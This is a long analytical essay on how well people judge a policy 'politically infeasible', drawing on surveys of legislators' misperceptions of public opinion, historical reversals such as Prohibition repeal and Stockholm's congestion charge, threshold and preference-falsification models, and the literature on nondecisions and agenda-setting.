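The best-known evidence comes from *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron 2017; final journal version 2018). In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for American state legislatures, many of them already in office, and 1,803 replied, about one in five. The candidates estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a 2014 survey that had put almost identical statements to 56,200 members of the public.

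| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for long-employed undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Letting employers and insurers refuse to cover birth control | 44% | 47% |
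| Letting police question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |

On all seven issues, the politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than those constituents were. Both parties made this mistake, but Republicans' errors were larger. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed that their constituents opposed it by three to one. The errors remained when Broockman and Skovron looked only at sitting legislators, only at close districts or only at the opinions of people who vote.

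The politicians knew which districts were more liberal, but they underestimated support for liberal policies in nearly every district. A candidate could therefore tell which of two districts had more support for a gun bill and still be wrong about whether either had a majority for it.

Politicians overestimated by 12 points the support for letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally. That policy would also have been a change, so general pessimism about change doesn't explain these errors. The same bias makes a gun law look harder to pass than it is and an immigration crackdown look easier.

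Members of Congress get much of their advice from senior aides, who make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. Of those who answered, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Support for the carbon limits ranged from 50% to 82% across states and districts, so an aide who said most constituents opposed them would have been wrong almost anywhere. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

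Only 101 aides took part, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices were overrepresented, but the sample was otherwise much like Congress as a whole. Aides to members in closer races generally did no better. Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership ones did worse. In an experiment within the survey, aides judged letters from businesses to be more representative of their constituents' views than letters from ordinary constituents.

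### Replications and a dispute about measurement

The pattern extends beyond the United States. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Overall, 81% overestimated how conservative the public was, and the share ranged from 64% in French-speaking Belgium to 92% in Canada. The exception was immigration, where politicians in Canada and Germany thought voters were more liberal than they were. A German politician who relied on that impression would have underestimated how hard it was to admit more immigrants.

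*Do Political Leaders Understand Public Opinion Better than Backbenchers?* (Walgrave, Sevenans and colleagues, 2025) used the same interviews to compare leaders with other politicians. The 89 ministers, party leaders and parliamentary leaders in the sample were hardly more accurate than the rest, despite having pollsters and long experience. Politicians whom colleagues had named as especially good at reading the public were hardly more accurate either. A leader's claim that "the voters will never accept it" therefore deserves no more trust than a backbencher's, though she may know far better how her own party will vote.

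Researchers disagree about why politicians think voters are more conservative than they are. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians hear too much from conservatives, because in a 2008 survey Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. Pilet and colleagues tested this in the four countries they studied and found no consistent difference in contact, except on pensions. Another possibility is projection, in which people assume that others share their views. The Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Elites Misperceive the Public* reports work by Alexander Furnas that found projection among officials, lobbyists and media figures. But projection alone would make left-wing politicians think voters are further left than they are, and on most issues these politicians err in the other direction.

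Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) argue in *Beyond the mean* that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the question, because politicians tend to think about groups of constituents and struggle to summarise them in one number. They asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and also to draw the whole spread of opinion in their municipality. The averages of the drawn distributions were much closer to the truth, and the conservative bias fell by half. Politicians' tendency to project their own views onto constituents seemed to explain the difference between the parties, since it added to the bias among right-wing politicians and offset it among left-wing ones.

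This could matter a great deal for judgements of feasibility. If the gap on background checks also fell by half, American politicians would have put support at about 66% instead of 48%, and would have known that most of their constituents were in favour. But Dias and colleagues measured general ideology, so the result may not carry over to gun laws. It is also unclear which figure politicians use in practice. A politician who dismisses a bill in passing probably hasn't pictured the whole spread of opinion first.

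It would also help to know whether politicians can tell which way opinion is moving, since a bill's deadline may be years away. The University of Antwerp's *POLPOP III* project planned to test this by surveying politicians in 15 countries in 2025.

### Whether better polling corrects the error

Showing politicians polling data does not always correct their misjudgements of public opinion. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website with estimates of opinion in their own districts. 11% looked at it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

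In the first experiment, according to Kalla and Porter's earlier draft, each legislator who logged in could see figures on four of eight issues, either for their own district or, as a placebo, for a whole region of the country. An academic with no visible connection to the website surveyed them at least two weeks later. The legislators' estimates were off by about 18 points on average, whether they had seen their own district's figures or none at all.

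Only 22% of the legislators who logged in, fewer than 60 people, answered the later survey. According to the draft, the true effect could have been as large as a one-third reduction in error. The experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that most legislators won't look at free polling, but weaker evidence that polling has no effect on those who do.

In 2008, however, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a one-time tax rebate and sent the results to some legislators but not others. The legislators who received them voted more in line with their constituents. Few legislators have a settled view on an issue as obscure as a tax rebate, unlike abortion or gun control. So a favourable poll might revive an obscure proposal that people have dismissed as infeasible, but it is unlikely to help a well-known one much.

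### When the public misjudges itself

Ordinary people also misjudge each other's views. Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber documented it in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (2022). They surveyed about 6,000 Americans, who guessed on average that 37% to 43% of the country supported policies such as a carbon tax and a Green New Deal. Actual support was 66% to 80%.

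Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight climate change, but respondents guessed, on average, that 43% of others would. This underestimate may last partly because people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet.

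Both studies are good evidence that people underestimate how much support others express in surveys. They are weaker evidence about what people would put up with, because respondents who agree to give up 1% of their income don't have to pay it. A legislator may underestimate how many voters say they support a carbon tax and still be right that support will shrink once they see their petrol bills.

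### Popular policies that failed

A policy can have wide public support and still be politically infeasible. In April 2013, a proposal to extend background checks for gun buyers to gun shows and internet sales got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Politicians underestimated public support for the idea by 36 points the following year, but anyone who had predicted that the proposal would fail was right. A small number of people who care intensely about guns can matter more to a senator than a large majority who mildly favour a new rule.

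People who predict that a bill will fail are also usually right, because most bills do. In the US Congress of 2021 and 2022, members introduced about 15,000 bills and about 360 (2.4%) became law, so someone who predicted that every bill would fail would have been right more than 97% of the time.

That figure makes Congress look more hostile to bills than it is. Members introduce many bills just to make a point, the same bill often appears in both chambers, and leaders fold dozens of small bills into one large one, which counts as a single law. More importantly, hardly anyone pushes seriously for most bills. The 2.4% is therefore closer to a bill's chance of adoption than to its political feasibility, and it is a poor guide to the prospects of a bill that a president fights for.

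*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) provides a better comparison. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy, and checks whether each change happened within four years. Changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted happened about 30% of the time, compared with about 43% for changes that 80% wanted. Political scientists dispute how much of this is due to the influence of the rich, but that dispute doesn't affect the adoption rates.

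Even with overwhelming public support, a proposal is more likely to fail than to pass within four years. But somebody who had dismissed all of these very popular changes as impossible would have been wrong about 43% of them. Pollsters mostly ask about ideas that are already under discussion, so these rates don't apply to a proposal that no politician has taken up.

The Incidental Economist puts the sceptic's view differently, arguing that Congress weeds out the political duds and, if anything, has "a high false negative rate", meaning that it rejects many proposals that deserved to pass. That may be so, but it is a criticism of Congress, and the people who predicted the rejections were still right. It even makes their predictions safer, since a legislature that rejects good bills along with bad ones is easier to forecast.

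### Support that came after the policy

A poll taken before a policy exists can be accurate and still mislead, because people may change their minds after living with the policy. The usual example is Stockholm's congestion charge, which drivers pay to enter or leave the inner city. Before the 2002 election, the city's leading Social Democrat promised that there would be no charge in the coming term. The national Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support in parliament, and the Greens asked for a trial of the charge in return.

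Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge ran from January to July 2006. The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) that only about a third of residents supported the charge just before it began. Traffic into and out of the inner city then fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, 53% of the city's valid votes were for keeping the charge. The centre-right parties that won the national election on the same day had opposed it, but they made it permanent in 2007 and spent the revenue on roads. Within a few years about 70% of residents supported it.

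In 2005, a poll correctly showed that most people in Stockholm were against the congestion charge, which was decent evidence about the chance of introducing it. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the charge couldn't last, because the poll was poor evidence about whether the city would keep it.

Stockholm's congestion charge is famous partly because it turned out so well. In Edinburgh, about three-quarters of voters rejected a charge in a 2005 referendum, before the city had tried one. Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a charge in 2013, and the following year 57% of voters voted to scrap it. The vote was advisory, and the politicians kept the charge. Experience with a policy can win people over, but not always a majority, and politicians have to introduce the policy first.

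### Schoeck's proposed history

In September 1957 the sociologist Helmut Schoeck spoke about the phrase "politically impossible" to the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market economists and writers. He thought politicians mostly used it for things they could do but didn't dare to. He suggested a doctoral dissertation on "political impossibilities" that proved possible once people tackled them without fear.

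One of his examples was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920 under the Eighteenth Amendment. He said the journals of the late 1920s repeatedly claimed that repeal was politically impossible. He didn't cite any, but Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, one of the amendment's main sponsors, said in 1930 that there was as much chance of repeal as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed the repeal in December 1933.

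Sheppard had reasons for his confidence. Repeal needed two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 48 states could block it, and the country had never repealed an amendment. Then the Depression made the jobs and taxes from legal alcohol much more attractive, and the Democrats, who had promised repeal, won the 1932 election in a landslide. Congress also sent the question to specially elected conventions instead of the state legislatures, where rural districts that favoured Prohibition had more than their share of seats. Sheppard had probably been counting on those legislatures to block repeal.

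The repeal of Prohibition refutes the claim that repeal had no chance, since an event with no chance can't happen. It wouldn't refute someone who had more carefully given repeal a 10% chance within five years in 1930, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

Schoeck also gave an example of the opposite mistake. In May 1954, shortly after the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools, he privately asked a number of prominent sociologists and anthropologists whether they expected disturbances in the South. All of them said everything would be calm. The only evidence for this is Schoeck's memory of the conversations three years later, in a speech about how badly intellectuals judge these things, and he named nobody.

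In 1956 about a hundred Southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the ruling. Three days before Schoeck gave his talk, the Arkansas National Guard kept nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and later that month President Eisenhower sent in the army to escort them. One Virginia county closed its public schools for five years to avoid integrating them.

Ten years after Brown v. Board of Education, only about 1% of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. By the early 1970s the great majority did, largely because Congress had let the government withhold money from segregated schools and the courts had stopped tolerating delay. A scholar who expected quick and peaceful compliance was badly wrong, and so was anyone who concluded from the first ten years that schools would never desegregate.

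A third example in the talk counts against Schoeck's view. He recalled a reviewer in *The Economist* who called any return to the gold standard a complete political impossibility. Schoeck disagreed and pointed to a German journal that wanted governments to move towards gold. Nearly seventy years later, no major economy has returned to the gold standard, so the reviewer was right. The dissertation Schoeck had in mind would have left this reviewer out.

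### Why a list of reversals gives no error rate

A collection of policies that passed after politicians called them impossible can't show how often such judgements are wrong. Suppose that over fifty years politicians call 1,000 proposals impossible and 20 of them pass. A historian collecting reversals could fill a book with those 20. If 400 had passed, the historian would pick the 20 best stories and the book would look much the same, even though the politicians would have been wrong 40% of the time instead of 2%.

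A list of policies that passed after being called impossible shows that confident people have been wrong. The individual cases can also show how, as when Congress sent the repeal of Prohibition to state conventions instead of the legislatures. But to work out how often such judgements are wrong, somebody also has to count the proposals that were called impossible and never passed, and few people remember those.

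A researcher could measure how often these judgements are wrong by choosing the claims before looking at the outcomes. She might search all newspapers and the Congressional Record from 1995 for phrases such as "politically impossible" and "dead on arrival", then draw 200 of the results at random. For each one she would record who said it, when, about which proposal and for what reason. If the speaker gave no deadline, she could apply a standard set, perhaps two, ten and twenty years. Someone who didn't know the outcomes would decide what counted as passing, to reduce the risk of counting a watered-down version as a success in one case and a failure in another. Then she would find out whether anybody seriously tried to pass the policy, whether it passed and whether it lasted.

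She would also need a comparison group of similar proposals from 1995 that nobody had called impossible. If 3% of the proposals called impossible passed and 4% of the others did, the speakers knew almost nothing except that most proposals fail. If 30% of the others passed, the speakers could tell which proposals were less likely to pass, and their judgements deserve attention.

Suppose that sponsors seriously tried to pass 50 of the 200 proposals judged politically impossible within twenty years and succeeded with 6, while none of the other 150 passed. The verdicts were wrong 3% of the time as forecasts of what would happen, since 6 of the 200 proposals passed. They did worse as judgements of political feasibility, because 12% of the serious attempts (6 of 50) succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

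Even the 12% would need careful interpretation. Sponsors choose which proposals to pursue, as presidents do with health bills, so the 150 untried proposals probably had worse prospects than the other 50. But some sponsors may have given up on proposals with good prospects because everyone told them the idea was impossible. The researcher could look for these cases in memoirs and letters, but she would find only the sponsors who admitted giving up for that reason.

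## How calling a policy impossible can help to make it so

Saying that a bill cannot pass can help to defeat it by changing what people expect. When colleagues and commentators call a bill hopeless, the legislators, donors and campaigners who might have backed it turn to something else. Then either nobody introduces the bill, or somebody introduces it with little help and it fails. The prediction seems to have been right, and the next person who suggests the bill hears that it has never got anywhere.

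Suppose the health bill has a 40% chance of success if a president fights for it, and there is a 50% chance that a president does so in any four-year term. Its chance of adoption in a term is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If people in Washington decide that the bill can't pass, and the chance of an attempt falls to 5%, the chance of adoption falls to 2%. A president who tried would still have a 40% chance of success, but presidents now rarely try, so the 40% estimate usually goes untested and people who predict that the bill won't pass are right 98% of the time. The average wait for a first attempt would be 20 terms, or 80 years.

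The lack of a law is therefore poor evidence that the bill could never pass. Imagine an optimist who thinks a serious attempt has a 40% chance and a pessimist who thinks it has a 4% chance. If attempts are as rare as 5% per term, the optimist expects a term to end without the law 98% of the time and the pessimist expects it 99.8% of the time. Ten such terms in a row favour the pessimist by only (0.998 / 0.98)¹⁰, or about 1.2 to 1. A single serious attempt that failed would favour the pessimist by 0.96 / 0.6, or 1.6 to 1. So one real defeat is stronger evidence than forty years without the law. (This assumes that presidents don't avoid the bill because they have already counted the votes. If they do, their reluctance is evidence too.)

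*Ignore All Arguments About What Is “Politically Feasible”*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, calls "It can't happen" a self-fulfilling prophecy. When children asked Senator Dianne Feinstein to support the Green New Deal, she told them she knew what could pass the Senate and what couldn't. The article argues that it couldn't pass partly because senators give up before the fight. Another Current Affairs article, *They Always Call You Unrealistic*, makes a similar argument about journalists. During Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, a writer in the Atlantic dismissed his plan for free childcare partly because the state legislature had shown no interest in the necessary tax. The article responds that legislators read the Atlantic, so dismissing the plan adds to the opposition.

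This is plausible, but neither article shows how large the effect is. Legislators who already hated the tax would have opposed it without a magazine's influence.

### Ten legislators

Low expectations can also make an attempt less likely to succeed, because legislators watch one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives a simple model of this, in which a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was riots, but he also suggested applying the model to strikes and voting.

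Suppose ten legislators differ in how many others must back the health bill before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first backs the bill alone, the second follows, those two are enough for the third, and eventually all ten back it.

Suppose a columnist calls the bill impossible, and the legislator with threshold 1 decides to wait for two colleagues instead of one. The legislator with threshold 0 still joins, but nobody is willing to be second. Support stops at one legislator, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

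The damage depends on whom the columnist discourages:

| Change in thresholds | Legislators who join |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One legislator's rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| One legislator's rises from 4 to 5 | 4 |
| One legislator's rises from 9 to 10 | 9 |
| Everyone's rises by 1 | 0 |

Eight of the nine legislators who don't back the bill haven't changed their minds, but a reporter who saw only one legislator back it would probably write that the other nine opposed it. The sponsor could still get all ten to join by persuading just one of the two legislators with threshold 2 to join early.

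Granovetter found a similar jump when the thresholds followed a bell curve instead of a neat row. He took 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied the spread of their thresholds. Around six people acted when the standard deviation was just below about 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just above.

He also reports simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends than to strangers. In groups like these, it is easier to stop a movement than to start one. When the thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99, everyone would have acted without the effect of friendship, but with it the most common result was that only one person acted. When nobody had a threshold of 1, only one person would have acted without that effect, and friendship rarely raised the number above five or ten.

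The model assumes that people become more willing to join as others do, but they can also become less willing. Political Science Now, discussing protests in Germany, points out that activists who expect a large turnout may stay at home and let others do the work. A senator whose vote is no longer needed may likewise vote no to please her donors. Granovetter also admits that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so his model is better at explaining a surprising result afterwards than at predicting one.

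### Hidden opinions in East Germany

Counting supporters is harder still when people hide what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. They weigh the punishment for speaking out against the discomfort of pretending, and the punishment usually matters less as the opposition grows.

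In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government at first. If people come to expect that 10% of the public will side with the opposition, fewer than 10% do, so expectations fall and support for the opposition returns to zero. If they expect 30%, more than 30% do, and the opposition keeps growing until everyone has joined it. The tipping point is an expectation of 20%. People's private opinions are the same in both cases. This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, like Americans' underestimate of support for climate policy, but here fear helps to sustain it.

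East Germany is a good example. In June 1953, about 500,000 people took part in a revolt, which the authorities crushed with the help of Soviet troops. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*). On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig (Deutschlandmuseum, *The SED hates Mondays!*). Nine weeks later, on 6 November, more than 300,000 people demonstrated in the city, and the Berlin Wall fell within days.

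Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, stress that no group organised the Leipzig gathering of 9 October and that the government didn't try to break it up. After that, anyone who had stayed at home out of fear had a reason to go the following Monday.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communism so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. The speed of events is decent evidence that they had hidden their dislike, since 300,000 people are unlikely to have turned against their government in nine weeks. It is weaker evidence that they had misjudged the chances of an uprising.

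Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents at the end of 1990, and many said they had believed that their own participation in the previous year's protests would make a difference. Lohmann objects that by then they knew the protests had succeeded, and doubts that they would have given the same answers after a failure. Opp replied that surveys from 1990 suggest the protesters had overestimated their chance of success. If so, false hope helped to make the revolution possible, but recollections from a year later aren't enough to establish that.

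Lohmann also shows that people don't need false hope to take part. In her model, ten people are deciding whether to revolt, and the government falls if at least three do. Each would gain 1 from its fall and has a private cost of joining between 0 and 1. If they all expect the others to stay at home, they all stay at home, because one person can't succeed alone. A claim that the revolt has no chance is then true for as long as everyone believes it. But with different expectations, each of the same ten people could join with a probability of about 28%, giving a 57% chance that the government falls.

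Other things besides expectations changed in 1989. The New York Review of Books notes that Germans and Hungarians give much of the credit to the reform communists in Hungary who opened the border and let East Germans escape. The Soviet Union also kept its troops in their barracks, whereas in 1953 its tanks had stopped the protests even though half a million people were willing to join in.

### Obstacles that optimism does not remove

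Many obstacles would remain even if everyone expected the policy to pass. Suppose the health bill needs the consent of a committee chair whose state depends on insurance companies. If she will refuse whether the bill has 40 other supporters or 99, changing her expectations won't help. Kuran's theory also allows for this. In another of his examples, too few people are willing to join even a popular revolution, so no rise in the opposition's expected support can start one.

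Calling a policy possible doesn't make it so, and may even make it harder to pass. Current Affairs quotes the sociologist Paul Starr, who warned supporters of Medicare for All that they would face not just insurers but the whole health care industry, nearly a fifth of the American economy. Hospitals have little reason to spend money fighting a bill until it looks likely to pass. Good news about the bill therefore attracts supporters who were waiting for others to join, but it also prompts opponents to start fighting.

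The magazine draws a much stronger conclusion, that people should completely ignore anyone who says a policy can't be done. It cites surprises such as the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, but leaves out the times such warnings were right.

Current Affairs also gives the example of an employee who asks his boss for $100,000, and whose friend then tells the boss he would settle for $50,000. The friend should have kept quiet in front of the boss. But if the friend knew that the firm could pay no more than $60,000, the employee would have wanted to hear it before the meeting. The magazine's article about Mamdani is more careful, acknowledging that people who fail repeatedly may be unable to win.

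### The cost of a failed attempt

A sponsor can't safely ignore the pessimists and test whether a bill will pass, because a failed attempt can make the next one harder. Legislators who take an unpopular vote for a losing bill may refuse to do it again, allies may move to other causes, and opponents can point to the defeat. President Clinton's health plan collapsed in 1994, and his party lost both chambers of Congress that November. No president made another serious attempt at universal coverage until Obama in 2009. The defeat was surely not the only reason, but it made health reform look like an electoral risk.

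A sponsor can estimate whether an early attempt is worth the risk. Suppose that the bill has a 10% chance this year and would have a 40% chance in two years, after an election that should help her side. If a defeat this year would cut the later chance to 20%, trying both times gives her

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

or 28%, so she should wait for the 40%. If a defeat would do no harm, trying both times gives her 46%. The early attempt is worth making only if a defeat would leave the later chance above about 33%.

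A defeat can also be useful, because a recorded vote shows who refused and lets voters punish them. Waiting is dangerous if everyone does it. The economist Clarence Philbrook saw that policy advisers never commit themselves if each waits for the others.

### Testing whether expectations are the obstacle

Granovetter says that his model is of little interest when most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people then do the same thing whatever others do. This suggests a test for sponsors, which is whether the holdouts would change their position if they knew that enough others would join them.

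The health bill has 52 firm votes and needs 60, and 12 other senators are persuadable. The sponsor could ask each of the 12 to sign a promise to vote yes. Someone they all trust would keep the promises secret and publish them only if at least eight senators signed, so nobody would take a risk for a bill that falls short. If nine sign, the obstacle was mostly the expectation that the bill would fail, and publishing the promises removes it. If three sign, most of the others have another reason to refuse, and the sponsor will have to change the bill, offer them something or wait for an election.

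Either result of the test can mislead. A senator who is sure that there will never be eight promises can sign just to please the sponsor, so the promise has to be binding once it is published. Another may refuse because she is holding out for a concession or thinks the bill is bad, so a refusal doesn't prove that a senator's interests are fixed.

American states have run something close to this test with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Member states promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of the electors, 270 of 538, have joined, so no state has to change its system alone. By 2024, states with 209 electors had joined, counting the District of Columbia, and all of them had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020. Fear of going first can't explain why the Republican states stayed out. Their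 legislators probably think the present system helps their party, or prefer it on principle, and hearing that the compact is about to succeed is unlikely to change their minds.

When nobody can collect promises, an analyst can watch what happens after a bill's chances improve. Suppose the health bill unexpectedly gets through a hostile committee. If senators were holding back because they expected it to fail, some of them should come out in support without any new concession. If their interests were the obstacle, their positions should not change, and the groups that would lose money should start spending more to stop the bill. Before the committee votes, the analyst should write down which senators she expects to change position, because afterwards it is easy to find an explanation that fits either result.

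## Signs that the label is being used to block an idea

A sponsor can count votes or collect secret promises only after somebody has drafted a bill, and many ideas never get that far. If a committee never receives a proposal for universal health insurance, it doesn't have to reject one, and no member has to defend a vote against it.

### Keeping a proposal off the agenda

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that whoever defines the alternatives holds the supreme instrument of power. For example, the staff of a health committee might compare a small subsidy, a larger subsidy and a tax credit. The members might then argue for weeks and choose the larger subsidy by a wide margin. They would have chosen freely, but whoever drew up the list would already have made the biggest decision by leaving out universal insurance.

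Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, called this the second face of power. The first face is visible in open fights that one side wins. The second operates when people sustain values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from coming up. In one of their examples, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits there in silence, so the minutes record no disagreement. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to be a minority of one, or assume that the university would shelve his proposal forever.

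Bachrach and Baratz took their evidence from New Haven, Connecticut, which Robert Dahl had studied for *Who Governs?* (1961). The mayor, Richard Lee, had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to support his urban renewal programme. The commission didn't start any proposals or veto any of Lee's, and Dahl concluded that it had hardly any power. They replied that it might have had so much power that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose. Dahl himself had noted Lee's skill at judging what the commission would accept.

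Suppose Lee had 20 ideas and expected the commission to reject 12 of them. He would propose only the other 8, and all 8 would get through. The commission would have kept 12 ideas from being proposed without vetoing any. A powerless commission would also veto nothing, so an observer can't tell the two apart by counting vetoes.

Lee might also have misjudged how the commission would respond to some of the 12 ideas. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, mention people who give way to what they think someone else wants and later learn they misread him. If the commission would have accepted 5 of the ideas, Lee's guess stopped those 5 even though nobody had opposed them.

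This is hard to study because researchers can't easily observe something that didn't happen. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, Wolfinger (1971) objected that the necessary data are difficult or impossible to gather, and that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on the subject. Wolfinger, who had observed Mayor Lee's administration closely, also noted that by the early 1960s people in New Haven thought the mayor controlled the commission. By one measure, the city's renewal programme came to $790 per resident in 1966, compared with an average of $54 for all cities. That suggests Lee was willing to act boldly, although business leaders may have wanted the redevelopment as much as he did.

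Wolfinger also complained that the idea had grown to cover everything. In a 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz defined a "nondecision" so broadly that, as he read it, a decision-maker commits one with every win. They even counted a Baltimore business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, because it helped keep the city's militants isolated. This is a good objection, and it also applies to complaints about political feasibility, because a charge of blocking is uninformative if every defeat counts as blocking.

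Bachrach and Baratz answered the charge that their approach requires mind-reading by pointing out that courts infer people's intentions from their behaviour all the time. Another way to address the problem is to compare similar places. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, didn't pass one until 1962, and the company had hardly needed to say anything. The comparison is suggestive, though two towns can differ in many ways besides who owns the steelworks.

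A person who says a policy is infeasible is much easier to study than a steel company that says nothing, because researchers can examine the speaker and the statement.

### "It would make no difference anyway"

The economist Albert Hirschman studied arguments closely related to the "politically infeasible" label in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three types: perversity (the reform will worsen the problem), futility (it will change nothing) and jeopardy (it will endanger the gains of earlier reforms). For example, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that extending the vote would be futile because a small elite would go on ruling whoever voted.

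A futility argument is about what happens after a law passes, whereas "politically infeasible" is about whether it will pass and last. Both let a speaker sympathise with a proposal and still refuse to discuss it, because weighing the benefits of something that will achieve nothing seems pointless. A speaker can easily shift from one to the other. If a sponsor produces 60 firm votes for her health bill, she has answered the claim that it can't pass, but not the claim that insurers would find a way around it.

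Giving an argument a name doesn't refute it, of course. Some laws really do change nothing, usually because nobody enforces them.

### Missing obstacles and moving ones

The easiest sign to spot is that the speaker names no obstacle. The committee chair who declares universal insurance "dead on arrival" gives her staff nothing to investigate. Naming a vague obstacle is only slightly better. Current Affairs quotes Elaine Kamarck, a centrist policy expert, who predicted that, because of the insurance industry's power, talk of Medicare for All would end in a plan to let people buy into Medicare at 55. She may well be right, but in the quotation she doesn't explain which votes the insurers control or why they would accept a buy-in at 55.

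People often have good reasons for being brief. Kamarck was speaking at a conference, and nobody can defend every remark at length. Others know things they can't repeat. A party's vote counter may have heard privately from three senators that they will vote no. She can't name them, but she can say that the bill is three votes short and that she expects it to stay three short until the next election. Her colleagues can later check whether she was right.

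In other cases the speaker names a new obstacle as soon as somebody deals with the last one. A sponsor is told that her health bill can't pass because it has no financing, so she adds a payroll tax. Then she is told that it can't pass because employers hate the tax. She exempts small firms, and is told that the courts will strike the bill down.

All three objections could be correct. Most policies face several obstacles, people naturally mention the biggest first, and the sponsor created the second one herself when she fixed the first. The way to find out is to ask early on, "If I solve the financing, what else would stop it?" A serious opponent can produce a list, even if it is incomplete. If he discovers each new obstacle only after the last one has gone, he probably didn't base his verdict on any of them. (He may just not have thought about it very much, but then he hasn't supported his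 claim either.)

### Claims that no evidence can touch

One sign is that the person using the label seems unwilling to accept any evidence against it. For example, an opponent of a health bill says that voters will never accept the taxes. When a poll shows that most would, he replies that polls mean nothing. When told that another country has kept similar taxes for decades, he says that America is different.

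But his replies are not silly. Polls do overstate what people will put up with, and America is different. A person with good grounds for pessimism also *ought* to be hard to move. If he gives the bill a 2% chance and then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the bill will pass as if it won't, he should raise his estimate only to about 9%:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 5}{0.02 \times 5 + 0.98} \approx 0.09$$

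A speaker can raise his estimate of a bill's chances and still be right to say that it will probably fail, so an unchanged verdict is a poor sign of blocking. It is more revealing to ask him in advance what would raise his estimate, and by how much. Somebody who has thought about the question might say that a Republican co-sponsor would raise it from 2% to 10%.

Rules about who has to prove what can also protect a claim from evidence. The law professor Scott Hirst's proposals for corporate and financial regulation kept meeting the same few objections, which he analyzed in *The Thrusts and Parries of Policy Arguments* (2025). The most common was "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In its simple form, the critic claims that the present policy works well enough, which the proposer can dispute. In the more sophisticated form, the critic claims only that the proposer hasn't *proved* that the policy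 is failing.

By convention, the burden of proof falls on the person who wants a change, and Hirst thinks this convention is hard to challenge. But unlike courts, policy debates have no agreed standard of proof, and critics usually don't say what standard they have in mind. A critic can therefore go on saying "not good enough" for years without producing any evidence that the existing policy works. In one of Hirst's examples, Lucian Bebchuk argued that American companies have too few contested board elections. Two partners at a corporate law firm replied that nobody could determine the right number, and also that Bebchuk had failed to prove his case. If nobody can determine the right number, Bebchuk could never prove his case, and nobody could show that the existing number is right either.

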